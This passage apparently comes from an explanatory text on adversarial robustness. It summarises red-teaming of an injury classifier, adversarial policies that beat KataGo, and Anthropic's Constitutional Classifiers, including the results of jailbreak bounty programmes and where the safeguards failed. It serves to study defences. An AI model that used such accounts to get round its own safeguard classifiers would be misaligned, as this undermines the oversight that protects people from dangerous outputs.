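2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote texts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score.

These rounds added 18,910 labelled examples to the training data. Human judges can manage that many, but not the millions of attacked images in a CIFAR-10 training run. The researchers then measured how long contractors took to find a new failure.

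| Method of attack | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

An attacker using the tool for eight hours would therefore find about 18 failures instead of 37. This is an improvement but far from secure, especially since the aim was to avoid even a single failure. The remaining failures tended to be milder, with the injury implied more often than described. However, when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, because they searched differently.

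Adversarial training did not make the classifier worse on ordinary text. It missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples and rejected about a quarter of harmless ones both before and after the training. Rejecting so many harmless sentences would be unacceptable in an e-mail filter, but here the language model could write a replacement. Readers rated the filtered stories almost as highly as the unfiltered ones. A random test is a poor measure of security, however, since this one could not distinguish a classifier that takes 13 minutes to fool from one that takes 26.

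### Go programs and unrestricted opponents

The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack is valid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponents could make only legal moves, but during training they could query a copy of KataGo's network to learn how it would respond. They did not have to play well to beat KataGo, and even amateurs could beat them.

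The first opponent won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a new opponent, which exploited an unrelated weakness by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. The new opponent won all 1,048 games against the repaired program when it played without looking ahead.

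KataGo can also search before each move, and each position it examines is called a visit. At 4,096 visits, the program is much stronger than any human, but the new opponent still won 95.7% of games against the repaired version. It won 72% against the original version at 10 million visits. Human experts could learn the trick and use it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own adversarial training, in which some practice games started from positions that exhibit the ring weakness. The second alternated between training an attacker and training the program to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced the type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that Go programs commonly use. New opponents defeated all three:

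| Defended program | New opponent's method | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring capture | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | Ring capture | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring capture, opponent trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
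| Nine rounds of training | Ring capture, last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | Ring capture | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The separately trained opponent won most games at 512 visits but hardly any at 4,096, and attacks on the defended programs generally worked less often than the original attack on KataGo. But the attackers needed far less computation than the defenders. Training the separate opponent took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program it beat.

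### Why known attacks do not cover new ones

After nine rounds of training, the defended program won nearly all its games against every earlier opponent when allowed a little search. It had learned to counter the attacks it trained on, but not the idea they shared. Later attacks still captured a ring of stones but used a different arrangement inside it, and the program's defence did not carry over to them. A person who understands the trick can defend against all these versions about equally well.

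Training inside a norm ball depends less on past attacks, because PGD searches the ball again for every image. No comparable search covers all legal games of Go or all injurious sentences. Training in these domains therefore covers only the attacks that someone has found, and a low loss on those attacks does not limit the loss on others.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took much less computation than finding it. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. They conclude that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, and recommend developing faster ways to find varied attacks. They also suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, since their attackers trained against fixed copies. Ziegler and colleagues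 found that training on earlier kinds of attack slowed the later tool-assisted attack, which is some evidence that defences carry over to new kinds of attack.

### Safeguard classifiers around language models

Developers of language models face the same problem with jailbreaks, because a prompt can take any form. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's defence, in which one separate classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and use language models to generate training examples from it. They can update the classifiers by editing the list.

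The main test concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and graders compared the answers with those of an unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

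No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail the unprotected model gave. When the graders required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no participant got answers to more than six. Participants still extracted some harmful information, so the test supports the claim that the defence resists universal jailbreaks, but not that it blocks every harmful answer.

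The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. Human attackers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, not on this version.

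Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had people test a later version of the original design. Participants found four strategies that got the model to answer every target question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Their new design evaluates each answer together with its prompt, because an answer can look harmless by itself. A classifier that needs very little computation reads the language model's internal activations and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

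The table compares four safeguard designs. A serious failure is a strategy that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The second column gives the computation each design needs relative to the original.

| Design | Computation | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, separate checks | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
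| Prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Same, in two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final, with activations | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the refusal rate improved less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their own version of the original design refused only 0.073% of requests.

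The evidence for greater security is weaker. Participants made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak. At the original design's failure rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average. If attempts were independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts by the same person are not independent, which makes the comparison even less certain.

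A bounty programme can also miss attacks that more capable attackers would find. Participants in the programme for the two-stage system found no strategy that made it answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort.
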